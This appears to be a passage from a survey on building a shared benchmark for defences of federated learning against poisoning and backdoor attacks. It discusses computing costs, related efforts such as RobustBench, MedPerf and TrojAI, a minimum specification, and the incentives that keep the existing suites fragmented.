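| Plan | Runs for ten defences | Runs per defence |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 4,800 | 480 |
| Attack-free runs not repeated | 3,750 | 375 |
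| Attack-free runs not repeated, attacks screened first | 1,530 | 153 |

Screening removes about two-thirds of the runs. Because it uses only one seed, it may drop the worst attack by chance, but keeping two attacks for each defence reduces that risk. If a run takes an hour, testing a new defence then takes about six days on one GPU. Croce and colleagues report that testing each of four models on RobustBench took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours, so the federated test would still take at least ten times as long.

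A benchmark can also save computation when attacks start late. If training lasts 1,000 rounds and every attack begins after round 500, the first 500 rounds are the same for all of them. Testing eight attacks at three fractions of malicious clients would take 24,000 rounds if each run started from the beginning, but 12,500 if they all started from one model saved at round 500.

A shared benchmark takes more work to maintain as it lists more defences. To add an attack at three fractions of malicious clients, the maintainers have to retrain every listed defence, which takes 450 runs for 10 defences and 2,700 for 60. RobustBench's maintainers only have to run the new attack on models they have already stored.

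### Other ways to organise a test

A federated benchmark could borrow from how some institutions have organised tests, although those tests measured other things. MedPerf, a project of the industry consortium MLCommons, sends finished medical models to hospitals, which test them on their own patients' data and share only the results. This gives a benchmark access to real hospital data. But taking part in hundreds of training runs, some of them deliberately poisoned, would demand much more of a hospital than evaluating a finished model once.

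The British and American governments ran a pair of prize challenges for privacy-enhancing technologies in 2022 and 2023. Teams built federated systems to detect financial crime or forecast infections, and red teams (groups paid to act as attackers) then tried to extract private information from the finalists' systems. Unlike a fixed list of attacks, a red team adapts to each defence, but its findings are hard to compare between years, and a prize challenge ends once it has a winner.

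TrojAI is more closely related to poisoning. The American intelligence research agency IARPA funds it, and the standards institute NIST runs the tests. Contestants submit software that has to detect which trained models contain a backdoor, and NIST runs it on models the contestants haven't seen. TrojAI therefore has a hidden test and a public body that maintains it, both of which the federated suites lack. But TrojAI tests detection in finished models, so it can't show whether a server would have kept the backdoor out during training.

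### A minimum specification

A first version of a shared benchmark needs enough fixed rules that two groups testing the same defence would get the same result, but it doesn't need to cover every threat.

| Part | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Two cross-device tasks divided by real users, and two cross-silo tasks with 5 to 50 organisations, each with a fixed model, data split and number of rounds |
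| Profiles | A stated attacker and a stated server for every result |
| Attacks | A public list for development and a withheld set for scoring, both with untargeted attacks and backdoors |
| Reference code | One tested version of each attack, baseline defence and score |
| Submission | Working code, settings fixed in advance, and a public description |
| Maintainer | A named group with computing time and staff for several years |

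RobustBench can accept a trained model, but a federated benchmark has to accept code, because the defence operates during training. The suites already have a suitable format. González and colleagues describe how a single configuration file in ByzFL sets the clients, data, attacks, defences and training settings, and Blades works in a similar way. A shared benchmark could publish such a file for each task and let developers change only the part that describes their defence.

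The reference code needs particular care because published descriptions of the same attack sometimes differ. In ByzFL, sign flipping computes a malicious update from the honest ones, while in Blades each malicious client reverses its own gradients during training. The formula that Li and colleagues print for A Little Is Enough also appears to contain a misprint, since it subtracts a multiple of the mean instead of the standard deviation. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.25, the correct malicious value is 0.975, but the printed formula gives 0.75. A programmer who relied on the paper would build a cruder attack that is much easier to detect.

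Small worked examples can catch such differences. González and colleagues give one in which three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), one malicious client flips the sign, and the trimmed mean returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). Every other suite's trimmed mean should return the same numbers. But the example wouldn't reveal a faulty attack, because any malicious values below the honest ones give the same result. A benchmark therefore has to check the output of attacks and defences separately.

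A shared benchmark also has to define its score exactly. ByzFL's worst-case score uses the highest accuracy the model reached at any time under each attack. If a model reaches 80% in round 300 and an attack ruins it in round 400, ByzFL still records 80%. The tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues have the same weakness. A shared benchmark could report both the final and the highest accuracy.

Withheld attacks create work for the maintainers, who have to write, run and regularly replace them. The maintainers could score new entries twice a year, each time publishing the old withheld attacks and writing new ones. Developers could run the public part of the benchmark at their own expense, and the maintainers would then repeat a random sample of those runs. If a fifth of a developer's results were wrong, repeating eight of them would uncover at least one error about 83% of the time.

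### Why has no suite become standard?

The computation required partly explains why no benchmark has become standard, but a standard could have started with small models and few attacks. Several suites exist, and their developers describe much the same problem. Li and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to establish a comprehensive benchmark suite, and presented Blades. In 2025, González and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a standardised framework, and presented ByzFL. *ATR-Bench* (Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues, 2025) also criticised the lack of standardised evaluation and presented a framework covering adaptation to different clients, robustness and fairness. It only reviews the literature on reasoning, which is also part of its name. In 2026, Raj and colleagues still found the field's methods hard to compare.

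Academic incentives probably explain much of this pattern. Researchers can publish a new suite as a paper, but usually not years of bug fixes to someone else's. Developers of a new suite also have to explain why the existing ones aren't good enough, which encourages them to stress differences.

Citation counts would therefore overstate the use of these suites, because some citations come from competitors explaining why they built their own. Better evidence of adoption would be a series of papers in which outsiders propose new defences and report their scores on the same version of a suite. RobustBench had similar evidence of adoption by 2021, when Croce and colleagues could cite papers that took their leaderboard as the state of the art and others that tested new attacks on its stored models. There is little sign of this for Blades, ByzFL or FLPoison. The best-documented use of FLPoison by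 another group is a speed test in which Dao and colleagues compared it with their own suite.

RobustBench had advantages that the federated suites lack. Croce and Hein's tests had already shown that dozens of published defences were weaker than reported, which gave developers a strong reason to care about the score. Storing the models cost $2 a month, and the evaluations ran on GPUs that the research groups already had. AutoAttack originally had its own leaderboard, but according to RobustBench's package page, the maintainers now actively maintain only RobustBench's, so the two don't compete. Federated learning also has many embarrassing results, including those of Khan and colleagues and Dao and colleagues, but it has no equally cheap way to check a new defence.

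The variety of deployments is a more fundamental obstacle. Performance on a hospital benchmark is a poor guide to performance on phones, and an average of the two would not be useful for either. RobustBench has separate leaderboards for different datasets and kinds of attack, and a federated benchmark could do the same. But researchers may still concentrate on one leaderboard. In 2021, 63 of RobustBench's 127 entries were on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, one of seven. Lorenz and colleagues doubt that results on CIFAR-10's small images apply to larger ones. Similarly, a federated benchmark could include a realistic phone task, but most papers might ignore it and use 100 simulated clients instead.

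Researchers can also overfit to a popular benchmark. Croce and colleagues found that attack developers had tested their methods so often on the same two models that the best and second-best attacks on one of them differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Developers of federated defences could likewise spend years on gains that hold only on the benchmark's tasks. Withholding attacks from developers helps, but a defence can still become specialised to the tasks' data if the tasks never change.

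### Would several specialised suites be better?

Some researchers may prefer not to have a single standard. Theorists and people who study backdoors on phones need different tests, and a suite built for one purpose is easier to run and change. A single standard could also entrench a bad assumption, just as habit has already entrenched the assumption that 20% of clients are malicious. Croce and colleagues admit that their restrictions could discourage research on the defences they exclude.

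The history of RobustBench partly supports this view, since its general leaderboard couldn't isolate the effect of the training method and *FastAT Benchmark* was created to do so. But *FastAT Benchmark* and *VanillaBench* are both defined by what they add to RobustBench, so a reader can work out how their results relate. Blades and BackFed have no such common reference, and a defence that scores well in one may never have been tested in the other. Its weaknesses could then go unnoticed. A suite limited to untargeted attacks, for example, would not have revealed FLTrust's weakness against the targeted attacks in FLPoison.

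The two positions are compatible if the specialised suites share a small core. Each suite could keep its own attacks and tasks, and also run two common tasks with plain averaging, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum. With three common attacks, one fraction of malicious clients and five seeds, that makes 90 runs, plus 30 without an attack. At an hour per run, the core would take five days on one GPU. If two suites gave clearly different results for the trimmed mean, their developers would know that the code or settings differed, and could find out why before anyone used the suites to compare new defences.
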